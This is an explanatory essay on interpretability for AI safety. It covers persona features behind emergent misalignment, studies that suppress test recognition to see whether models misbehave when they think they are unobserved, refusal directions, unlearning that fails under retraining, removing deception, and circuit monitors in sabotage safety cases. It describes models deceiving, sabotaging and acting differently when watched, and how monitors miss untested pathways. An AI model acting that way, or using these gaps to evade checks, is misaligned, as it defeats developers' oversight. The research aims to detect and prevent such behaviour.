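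The team compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream at every token. For the most promising features, they used the largest multiple that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

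| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0% |
| Steered with "toxic persona" | 57% |
| Steered with "sarcastic advice" | 43% |
| Steered with "sarcasm/satire" | 38% |
| Steered with "sarcasm in fiction" | 23% |
| Steered with "what not to do" | 15% |
| Steered with one of the other five | 6% to 9% |
| Trained on bad advice, not steered | 56% to 71% |
| Trained on insecure code, not steered | 20% |

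The toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to GPT-4o was enough to produce about as much misalignment as some of the training had, so the model already contained what was needed to give misaligned answers. Other features could do this too. On questions about power, 68% of answers were misaligned with the toxic persona feature added, compared with 78% for the sarcasm/satire feature.

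Subtracting a feature instead tests whether misaligned models depend on it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona reduced misalignment unevenly, almost eliminating it in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Something else must have sustained the misalignment in the second model, unless the subtraction was incomplete. The other nine features could also reduce misalignment when subtracted.

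The toxic persona feature became more active in every emergently misaligned model the team examined, without any steering. Adding it to the original model also made that model better at predicting the bad-advice training data, which explains why training would strengthen the feature. But when the team trained GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, the model gave some misaligned answers while the feature was barely active, though mostly when it was also becoming incoherent.

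Ten features that each produce the behaviour may work through fewer than ten mechanisms. Their directions are more alike than those of random features, especially among the sarcasm features, and all ten may act through the same later components. To find out, researchers would have to add one feature while blocking the others.

Some features protect against misalignment, but losing them is not enough to cause it. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity had fallen most during the harmful training. Restoring the strongest, which he calls the assistant persona, brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Yet many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour when he subtracted them from the original model. He describes the toxic persona as a driver of misalignment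 and the assistant persona as protective. Losing the protection is therefore at most one part of a sufficient cause, which must also include something that drives the behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models. Steering can disturb a model in many ways, so as a control they also steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those whose activity had changed most. At steering strengths that kept the models coherent, steering with the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features selected for their meaning. Most of the selected features had little effect, but a few had a large one.

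In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while harmful training produced at most 35% in any of the four models, so steering with that feature can't exactly reproduce the effect of training. In Gemma 2 9B, three features each exceeded 30%, and they produced different kinds of answers to the same question, from fantasies of being worshipped to rules about how men and women should behave.

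Vetter and colleagues also found that how strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well subtracting that feature would cure the misalignment. Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to cure it across the different kinds of harmful training, while subtracting another Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1%. A feature can therefore be sufficient to produce misaligned answers in one model without being the reason another model gives them.

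### Explaining one action

Claims about motive concern a single occasion. Suppose a model under test finds files that incriminate it and leaves them alone. It may have done so because it recognised the test.

The model with components A to E can represent this case. Let A be recognition of the test and B a tendency to behave well when tested. Let D be recognition that deleting the files would be wrong, E a tendency to avoid wrongdoing, and H leaving the files alone. If A, B, D and E are all active, H still occurs when A is removed. But A passes the NESS test because it is a necessary part of the sufficient pair A and B, so recognising the test was a cause of the good behaviour.

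If researchers suppress test recognition and the model still behaves well, they can't conclude that test recognition played no part. The statement "it behaved well because it recognised the test" would be true on this occasion, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the model would otherwise have deleted the files.

Suppose a model behaves well on 100 test prompts. Only the A–B pathway is complete on 9 of them, only D–E on 31, and both on 60. Test recognition contributed on 69 prompts, but suppressing it changes the behaviour on just 9. That figure greatly understates how often recognition was among the causes, but it is exactly the number of prompts on which the model would misbehave if it didn't recognise the test. Developers deciding whether to trust good test results mostly need to know how often that would happen.

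### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic has tried to measure this. The problem has become more pressing as its models mention tests more often, and Anthropic reports a significant rise in such remarks with Claude Sonnet 5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the experiment.

The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, which are invented scenarios in which a model could misbehave, apparently unobserved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none of them, but said in over 80% of its answers that it might be in a test. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers computed the other four from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the model's activity on "The following is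 a real scenario" from its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario".

They then steered the model away from each direction at every token. All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The misbehavior rate was 5% of prompts or less for most interventions, and 8% to 9% at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved on about 11% without any steering.

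As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength. This reduced the model's talk of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour, so a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The control is less exact for the four directions made from sentence pairs, because the researchers hadn't standardised their strength. They had also chosen steering strengths that gave the largest visible effect without garbling the answers, and the 8% to 9% is the highest result from 14 attempts.

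The effect varied between tests.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, test recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8% to 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The zero for financial crimes is only partly reassuring, because the model seldom mentioned a test there and there may have been little recognition to suppress. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from before the end of training was more sensitive to the same interventions. With some directions suppressed, it misbehaved on more of the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic infers from the final version's lower sensitivity that training had also improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

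The individual transcripts are harder to interpret. In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to destroy evidence and didn't mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted the files. This suggests the model had recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

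In another scenario, a steered model trained a system on private user data after writing that this broke the rules. In the terms used above, D was still active, so suppressing test recognition hadn't changed the model's behavior by making it overlook the wrongdoing.

A dormant pathway could also produce results like these, so Anthropic checked whether the features mattered in ordinary runs. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers without steering from the earlier version of the model, because the final one too rarely answered without mentioning a test. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in normal behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between answers.

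Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on newer models. In February 2026, it found that suppression in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and had limited effects on other tests. The passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, include the innocent explanation that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users. The commentary also notes that steering reduced what the model said about tests more than what it represented internally, so the suppression was incomplete.

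Anthropic also ran the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the results: the model cooperated more with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Both the size of the effect and the kind of misbehaviour seem to depend on the model.

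Recognising a test is also not sufficient for good behaviour. Anthropic studied its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with a tool that translates internal activity into text. Its *System Card* (2026) describes transcripts in which the model appeared to recognise a test, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it appeared to recognise that a test was checking whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. If the translations are right, recognition leads to good behaviour only in combination with something else. Most of these transcripts came from an early version and had already raised concern, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

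### Sole, contributing and idle causes

To find out what role test recognition played, researchers would also have to suppress the other possible causes of the behavior. Suppose the only other possible cause is recognition that the action would be wrong. Researchers could remove each alone and then both, and the pattern of results would differ depending on test recognition's role.

| Role of test recognition | Good behaviour without test recognition | Without recognition of wrongdoing | Without either |
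|---|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| One of two sufficient causes | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Works together with recognition of wrongdoing | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Idle | Continues | Stops | Stops |

"Sole" here means that every complete pathway ran through test recognition, though test recognition may still have needed other factors, such as B. The second row also fits a preempted cause, meaning a backup that was not used.

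Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested only the first of these removals. On the prompts where good behaviour stopped, test recognition was either the sole cause or worked together with another cause, provided that the steering removed only recognition. On the other 91 or more prompts, recognition played no part, was one of several sufficient causes, or wasn't fully suppressed. Incomplete suppression is a serious possibility because the researchers suppressed the 14 directions one at a time, and the model may represent the same suspicion in several places. Suppressing them together would be a better test, with random sets of 14 features as the control.

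The steering might also have suppressed some of the model's ethical judgement, because a direction labelled as suspicion of a test could carry some of that judgement too. Steering with random features doesn't control for this. Anthropic considers it unlikely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Researchers could also change the prompt, removing whatever makes a scenario look artificial while keeping the temptation. If realistic prompts and internal suppression cause misbehaviour in the same scenarios, a side effect of either method becomes a less likely explanation.

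Even a complete set of removals would leave the motive uncertain. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind a model of its principles, with no strategy involved. Suppressing that recognition would make such a model behave badly, but it would do the same to a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. To tell the two apart, researchers could suppress test recognition and restore the activity that represents the action as wrong. Good behaviour should then return if recognition had only served as a reminder, but not if the model had behaved well only because it thought someone was watching.

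## Does disabling a circuit remove a dangerous behaviour?

Disabling a circuit removes a behaviour only if nothing left in the model can still produce it. A common line of argument skips this condition:

1. This circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour.
2. We have disabled the circuit.
3. Therefore the model will no longer show the behaviour.

Disabling a circuit removes a dangerous behaviour only if the disabled components are a blocking set. This means they block the pathways that could produce the behaviour when people use the model, as well as those that were active in testing.

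In the A to E model, disabling A reduces how often H occurs from 36.1% of occasions to 10%. Also disabling B shuts down the whole A–B circuit but doesn't reduce H any further. Disabling A and D prevents H entirely, although A and D can't produce H by themselves.

The 10% figure depends on D being active a fifth of the time. If D were active 90% of the time after the model's release, H would occur 45% of the time with A disabled, more often than before the intervention. New kinds of prompts or further training could cause such a change.

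### Refusal: one direction or several?

Researchers have studied removal most closely for refusal, the tendency of chat models to turn down harmful requests. Refusal is a safeguard, but removing it raises the same question of whether disabling one part of the model stops the behaviour.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a chat model's activity was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Suppressing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The first result shows that refusal of those requests depended on the direction. The second shows that the direction can trigger a refusal, but neither result rules out other triggers.

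A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several such directions in models from three families. Directions at right angles could still interact in later layers, so the researchers counted two directions as independent only if suppressing one didn't change how strongly the model's activity expressed the other. Several directions met this standard, and suppressing any one of them weakened refusal. In one small model, suppressing several together had a larger effect than suppressing one.

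Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Suppressing just one of them weakened refusal, which would not have happened if each were sufficient alone. The results look more like an ADDER gate, in which the mechanisms' contributions add up and the model refuses when the total is high enough. The search also favoured directions whose suppression weakens refusal in an otherwise intact model, so it would tend to miss a backup that matters only after another mechanism has been disabled. The researchers acknowledge that undiscovered regions of the model's activity may also control refusal.

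Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of requests that lack necessary information. Each kind had its own direction, and most pairs of directions were only moderately similar. Suppressing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of several other kinds of request. Suppressing a direction common to all eleven kinds stopped 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals on a mixed set of harmful prompts, depending on the model.

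How much refusal depends on one direction may vary with training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1 billion parameters, training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, so that suppressing a single one has less effect. Disabling a blocking set found in one version of a model may therefore not block the behaviour in the next version.

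### Sufficient circuits and blocking sets for refusal

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) test the missing premise most directly in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They studied refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 64 harmful prompts for each circuit. First they kept normal activity only in the circuit and replaced the activity in all other connections with activity from a run with refusal suppressed. Then they replaced only the circuit's activity and left all other connections normal.

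| Connections in the circuit | Refusal in the intact model | Refusal with only the circuit intact | Refusal with the circuit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 93.8% | 95.3% | 20.3% |
| 10,699, found in two stages | 98.4% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| 10,699, found in a single search | 98.4% | 51.6% | 6.3% |

The 3,000 connections were fully sufficient for refusal, but the model still refused a fifth of the prompts with them disabled. The circuit in the last row reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, yet disabling it stopped nearly all refusals. How well a circuit reproduces a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well disabling it removes that behaviour, and vice versa.

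The 3.1% in the middle row is weaker evidence of a blocking set than it looks. When every connection carried the suppressed activity, the model still refused 31.3% of the prompts. Restoring normal activity outside the circuit lowered that to 3.1%, so some of the connections there must work against refusal under these conditions. The test is therefore not monotonic, and a low score can't rule out another pathway to refusal that those connections were counteracting.

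Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which developers do want to remove. They measured the gap between the model's behaviour when instructed to be sycophantic and when instructed not to be. On 300 questions, one intervention closed 54.5% of the gap, another closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%, leaving about a quarter of it. The combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, so there is no sign that either target was a backup for the other.

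### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Most methods adjust weights throughout the model rather than targeting a circuit, but the claim that the knowledge is gone depends on the same premise. Studies of unlearning also test what happens when someone trains the model again, which ablation studies usually don't. Anyone can retrain the model once its developer has published the weights.

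A model can learn any subject from enough examples, so relearning doesn't by itself show that the old knowledge was still there. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the right comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the forgotten material. That model shouldn't learn the material from harmless data that doesn't contain it, but unlearned models tend to recover it when trained on such data.

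In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an unlearned model returned to its original level within 50 steps of retraining, while a model that had never seen the data took 350. A model whose developers had confined the knowledge to designated weights during the original training also took 350 steps.

In more recent results, whether removal survives retraining varies with the method. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all performance on a test of hazardous biology returned after 200 steps of retraining, and that none of the methods it tested was robust. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard method's effectiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after brief retraining. A version hardened against retraining stayed at 0.74, but fell to 0.64 with more retraining data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that kept the model close to the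 reference model through modest retraining.

Slow relearning can mean that unlearning damaged the model's general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning. Two versions with little general damage regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some others regained little, but only because they had also lost their general abilities.

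Fast relearning does not prove that the information was still present either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model contains no information about the excluded data and still recovers in a single training step. By contrast, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with 1 billion parameters. That model needed over 20 times as much retraining data to catch up with an ordinary model as one simply trained without the medical texts. Relearning speed depends on how easily training can change the weights, as well as on what they already contain.

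Some knowledge comes back without retraining. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tests several methods by rewording questions, extending conversations and making the model's choice of words more random. Even with the best method, worst-case recovery was 28% for reworded questions, 32% over several turns and 38% under deliberate attempts at extraction. Only the prompts or the sampling had changed, so the original test prompts had not covered enough of the ways people might ask.

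### Removing deception

Deception is harder to define as a target, because a model needs to know the truth to answer honestly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) therefore tried to remove the model's tendency to lie in certain situations. Most of their prompts instructed the model to agree with a user who stated something false. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted what the same model said without that pressure.

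They then trained two 32-billion-parameter models, each on its own honest answers, with a short acknowledgement of the pressure added to the reasoning. Deception on new questions fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other.

But ten training steps on deceptive examples restored most of the behaviour. An automatic check for false claims had flagged 71% and 63% of the original models' answers on these questions. After removal it flagged 3% and 7%, and after the ten steps it flagged between 59% and 79%, even when the examples came from questions that the removal had never used. Training for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions didn't restore the behaviour in the versions that Tang and Khanna tested this way.

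They also gave ten deceptive examples to the original models, which then gave in to the user on 44% and 31% of the questions on which they had previously held firm. Restoring the behaviour therefore seems easier than teaching it, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions on which a model already holds firm may be the ones where its answer is hardest to change.

Measurements of the models' activity suggest why the behaviour returned so easily. The models still represented the pressure to deceive, and the training had added an opposing shift in the late layers. In the A to E model, this is like adding a component S that prevents H whenever S is active. All three pathways to H remain, so disabling S returns the rate of H to 36.1%. Opposing a behaviour in this way can work well in ordinary use, but it doesn't remove the pathways that produce the behaviour.

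In Tang and Khanna's experiments, a simpler version of the training taught the models to answer as though the pressure weren't there. It removed deception equally well and left scores on mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged. But the models kept only 2 of 30 secrets users asked them to keep, compared with 27 and 28 before, and they often ignored harmless instructions from the operator. The version that acknowledged the pressure largely avoided this damage. Training the simpler version to resist relearning made it withstand the ten-step test, but it failed under stronger retraining and used context even less well.

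The simpler version also shows how far removal can carry over to new situations. When the pressure was worded in unfamiliar ways, the rate of flagged answers fell from 23–75% to 3–10%. When the pressure came from an assigned persona instead, lying fell by only about half, from 44% to 21% and from 35% to 18%. Persona prompts were a small part of the training, so broader training might have worked better. The result supports the claim that the models stopped agreeing with false beliefs, but not the claim that they stopped lying.

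### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is located?

A successful edit does not necessarily show that researchers have found the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. They often find a location that seems responsible, change something there, and take the expected result as confirmation.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to particular layers shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They traced each fact by denoising a few layers at a time and measuring how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Then they edited one layer to make the model state something false, and repeated this at different layers. If the tracing had found where a fact was stored, edits should have worked best at those layers.

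The tracing results barely helped predict how well the edits would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. This is partly because the edits achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. If an edit succeeds at nearly any layer, its success at one layer is very weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

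*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used the activity of a 7-billion-parameter model to pick 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, then made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed pattern to those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the chosen heads worked much better than random ones, which seems to confirm that truthfulness is located in those heads.

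They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the chosen heads lost their advantage, except for a slight one on multiple-choice questions. Edits at 16 random heads were often as effective as edits at the chosen 16, and about as effective as retraining the whole model. When they edited single heads, 5 of the 24 they sampled at random matched the result of retraining the whole model, and none of those 5 had stood out in the original search.

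The residual stream helps explain this, because well-chosen edits at many different locations can affect the later layers through it and change the answer. A successful edit shows that changing that location is sufficient to change the behaviour, but the behaviour's normal cause may be somewhere else and still intact.

Which weights are changed may still matter for lasting removal. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in weights chosen in advance. They then measured how well the changes made by three unlearning methods picked out those weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515 for email addresses, compared with 0.915 for a method that was told the correct weights. Yet it was nearly as good as that method at making the model stop giving the addresses.

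The method that was given the correct weights was the best at preventing forgotten email addresses from leaking after the model was retrained on other people's details. For phone and driving licence numbers, the best ordinary method did equally well. Precise removal therefore seems to help, but not in every case. Knowledge may also be much less concentrated in an ordinary model than in one built for the test.

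*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) is more optimistic about ordinary models. It proposes aiming unlearning at the circuit that causes a model to recall a fact, and argues that other methods can pass behavioural tests while leaving this circuit intact. This supports checking the circuit as well as the output, but it doesn't show that no other circuit could recall the fact.

### The cost to other abilities

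Disabling a circuit can also remove a dangerous behaviour for the wrong reason, by damaging something the model needs for many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this across six tasks and five models by measuring whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if disabling it harms performance on its own task more than on other tasks. The table gives the results for consistency and then specificity, for two ways of finding circuits.

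| | Circuits of heads and MLPs | Circuits of single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the prompts (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is disabled, compared with other tasks' circuits | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

Heads and MLPs recur reliably in circuits, but mostly because every task needs them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Even disabling the components found in only one task's circuit usually damaged other tasks as much as that task. Addition was the exception. Disabling the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

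Neurons have the opposite problem. Disabling the few that recur across prompts did selective damage, except on the indirect object task, where it did none. But over 95% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit appear in the circuits of fewer than half the prompts. A developer who disabled only the recurring neurons would leave most of each circuit in place, and the test prompts might not reveal which of the remaining neurons matter for other requests.

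Using smaller units than whole heads and MLPs therefore reduces the collateral damage but makes the circuit less stable. Sparse autoencoder features had the same trade-off in the one model tested, where they behaved much like neurons. The results apply less directly to interventions on a single direction, like those on refusal, because these leave the rest of each component's activity unchanged.

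Which parts get disabled also depends on the search method. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the parts found in either, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Two developers using different methods could therefore disable quite different parts of a model and both say they had disabled the circuit for the same behaviour.

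### Testing a removal claim

Each of the failures above suggests a test.

| Test after the removal | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Use prompts from the intended setting, with triggers that played no part in finding the circuit | Pathways that the original prompts didn't activate |
| Reword requests, extend conversations and try deliberately to bring the behaviour out | A behaviour that is only harder to reach |
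| Disable other components whose importance has grown since the removal | Backup components |
| Measure unrelated abilities, including the use of instructions and context, and compare with removing random components of the same size and type | General damage that looks like removal |
| Retrain the model alongside a reference model that never had the behaviour | Pathways that are suppressed but easy to restore |

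The last test is hard to apply to deception, because no one has a version of the same model that never learned to deceive. Tang and Khanna instead tested how quickly the same examples taught the original model to deceive on questions it had answered honestly. Researchers might get a better comparison by training one model to have an unusual deceptive habit and keeping an otherwise identical model without it. They could then remove the habit from the first model and compare how quickly it relearned the habit with how quickly the second model learned it.

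If a model passed the first four tests, its developer could reasonably claim that the behaviour was rare on prompts like those tested, as long as the weights stayed the same. To claim a lower rate, the developer would need to test more independent prompts. The claim would cover a model on the developer's own servers, used for the tested purposes. It wouldn't cover new tools, much longer conversations or different kinds of pressure until someone had tested those.

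Before publishing the weights, a developer would also have to run the retraining test and state how much retraining the removal can withstand. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that a developer that keeps control of the weights can instead reapply the removal, with little compute, each time it trains the model further. The developer would still have to repeat the other tests, because further training can change which neurons matter. *CLUE* names this as a limitation of its method, which uses a circuit found before training begins to choose which neurons to change.

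## Can monitoring a circuit rule out dangerous behaviour?

A developer who can't remove a circuit without damaging the model can monitor it instead. A monitor measures the circuit's activity while people use the model and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Someone can then stop the session or read the transcript. Monitoring leaves the model's abilities intact. It also avoids the problem of backup components that become active only when another component is removed, because the original component keeps running and can trigger the alarm.

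Developers might claim that such an alarm goes off whenever the model does something dangerous, or that the dangerous behaviour is absent whenever the circuit is inactive. If neither claim allows exceptions, the two are equivalent, because both mean that the behaviour never occurs while the circuit is inactive. They hold only if every sufficient pathway passes through at least one component that the alarm monitors, so the monitored components must form a blocking set.

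### Four alarms on one system

In the A to E model, H occurs when (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E) is true, which happens on 361 of 1,000 occasions. The table compares four alarms over all 1,000.

| The alarm goes off when | Alarms | False alarms | Cases of H missed | H on quiet occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both active | 200 | 0 | 161 of 361 (44.6%) | 161 of 800 (20.1%) |
| A is active | 500 | 189 (37.8%) | 50 of 361 (13.9%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
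| A or D is active | 600 | 239 (39.8%) | 0 | 0 of 400 |
| Any pathway is complete | 361 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 639 |

The alarm on A and B monitors a sufficient circuit. It never gives a false alarm, because A and B together always produce H, but it misses nearly half of the cases of H. The alarm on A or D monitors a blocking set. It misses no cases, but about 40% of its alarms are false. A circuit's sufficiency is therefore a reason to trust an alarm that goes off, but not to conclude from a silent alarm that H is absent. Only the alarm in the last row avoids both kinds of error, and building it requires knowing every pathway.

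Once exceptions are allowed, the two claims also have different error rates. The alarm on A misses 13.9% of the cases of H, while H occurs on 10% of the occasions when the alarm stays quiet. The gap can be far larger for rare behaviours. Suppose a model commits sabotage in 10 of a million sessions and the alarm never goes off. Then 99.999% of the quiet sessions are harmless, although the alarm detected none of the sabotage. A developer who reports that quiet sessions are nearly always safe should also report what share of the dangerous sessions the alarm detects.

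Rare behaviours also make false alarms a bigger problem. If another alarm caught all ten cases of sabotage but also went off in 1% of the harmless sessions, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in a thousand would be real. Requiring more evidence before the alarm goes off would reduce the false alarms, but it could also cause missed cases, as it does in the model when the alarm requires B as well as A.

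A monitor can detect a behaviour by watching something that doesn't cause it. Someone who hears the factory hooters in Manchester can predict fairly well when people in London will stop work, though the hooters don't make them stop. Similarly, a component that every pathway to a behaviour activates would be a good one to monitor, even if it had no effect on the behaviour. Every pathway in a language model ends in the output, so a monitor that reads everything the model writes covers every pathway. It can still fail to recognise the behaviour, because a lie may read just like an honest answer. A monitor on internal activity might tell them apart, but only for the pathways it covers.

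### A pathway that the tests never used

Suppose researchers test the alarm on A with inputs that never activate D. H occurs on 290 of 1,000 occasions, always through A, and the alarm catches all 290. The results would be the same if D and E didn't exist. By the rule for sampling given earlier, they show that the miss rate is at most about 1%, but only for inputs like those in the test. In use, D is active a fifth of the time, and the miss rate is 13.9%. If D were active 90% of the time, the miss rate would be 37%.

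More tests of the same kind would make the error worse. After 100,000 such tests, the alarm would have caught all of about 29,000 cases, and the calculated upper limit on the miss rate would fall to 0.01%, but the miss rate in use would still be 13.9%.

Testing every kind of input is seldom possible. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many labelled examples it takes to certify that a trained model computes exactly the intended function. For several classes of model, it shows that this number can be exponentially large when the model has even slightly more capacity than the function requires. A real language model has far more capacity than any single task requires.

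After release, developers can find some of the missing pathways by reading a random sample of the sessions in which the alarm stayed quiet. In the A to E model, someone who checked 50 quiet occasions would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one case of H, and could then trace it to D and E. The check is much weaker for rare behaviour. If one in every 100,000 quiet sessions contains an act of sabotage, someone who reads 5,000 of them has about a 5% chance of finding one. The check also works only if the reader can recognise the behaviour from the transcript.

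### A safety case built on features

Claims about monitoring matter most when a developer uses them in a safety case to argue that a model is safe to release. A British defence standard, quoted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

In November 2024, Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a set of hypothetical examples, on Anthropic's research blog. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could contribute to catastrophic misuse, copy themselves or carry out AI research on their own. All three examples address the risk that such a model might sabotage Anthropic's work or safety tests. One relies on interpretability, and its argument goes roughly as follows.

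1. Use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to split the model's activity into features. Pick out the features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and those of medium concern, which are a problem only in some contexts.
2. Steer the model with features to find out whether it behaves differently when it believes it is in a test.
3. Monitor the features while people use the model. If those of high concern become active more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
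4. Check the whole method with a game. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular context, and the other tries to detect the problem with the same tools.
5. Conclude that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitoring.

These steps need different things to be true. In the table, completeness means that no pathway is missing from the set under study.

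| Step | Property it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the features | Completeness | A pathway with no feature on the list goes unwatched |
| Steering | Necessity, for the steered features as a group | If the model can recognise a test in some other way, its behaviour may not change |
| Monitoring, when it stays quiet | Necessity, for the watched features as a group | Each possible act of sabotage has to activate at least one of them |
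| Monitoring, when it goes off | Sufficiency, or something close to it | If the features are often active without a harmful plan, false alarms will force the developer to withdraw a safe model |
| The game between teams | Completeness | The misaligned models have to use the same pathways that a real one might use |

The conclusion depends on the rows about necessity and completeness. Evidence that a feature can produce sabotage supports only the fourth row, where it helps show that an alarm is genuine.

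*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a further difficulty with the search for features. Methods like sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that are active on some of their training inputs. The rule about withdrawing the model implies that features of high concern are almost never active in normal use, so ordinary data would rarely activate them. Goldowsky-Dill also points out that the usual way of labelling a feature requires examples on which it is active. Features of medium concern are easier to find because they are also active in harmless contexts.

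Researchers would therefore have to produce the dangerous behaviour artificially, for example by training a model to misbehave, and look for features in that model. If switching off a feature stops the model's sabotage, the model depended on that feature, but another model might reach the same behaviour differently, as Vetter and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment suggest. The evidence would be much stronger if a feature found in a few misaligned models were also active during every act of sabotage by many others, trained in different ways, than if it were tested only on the cases used to find it.

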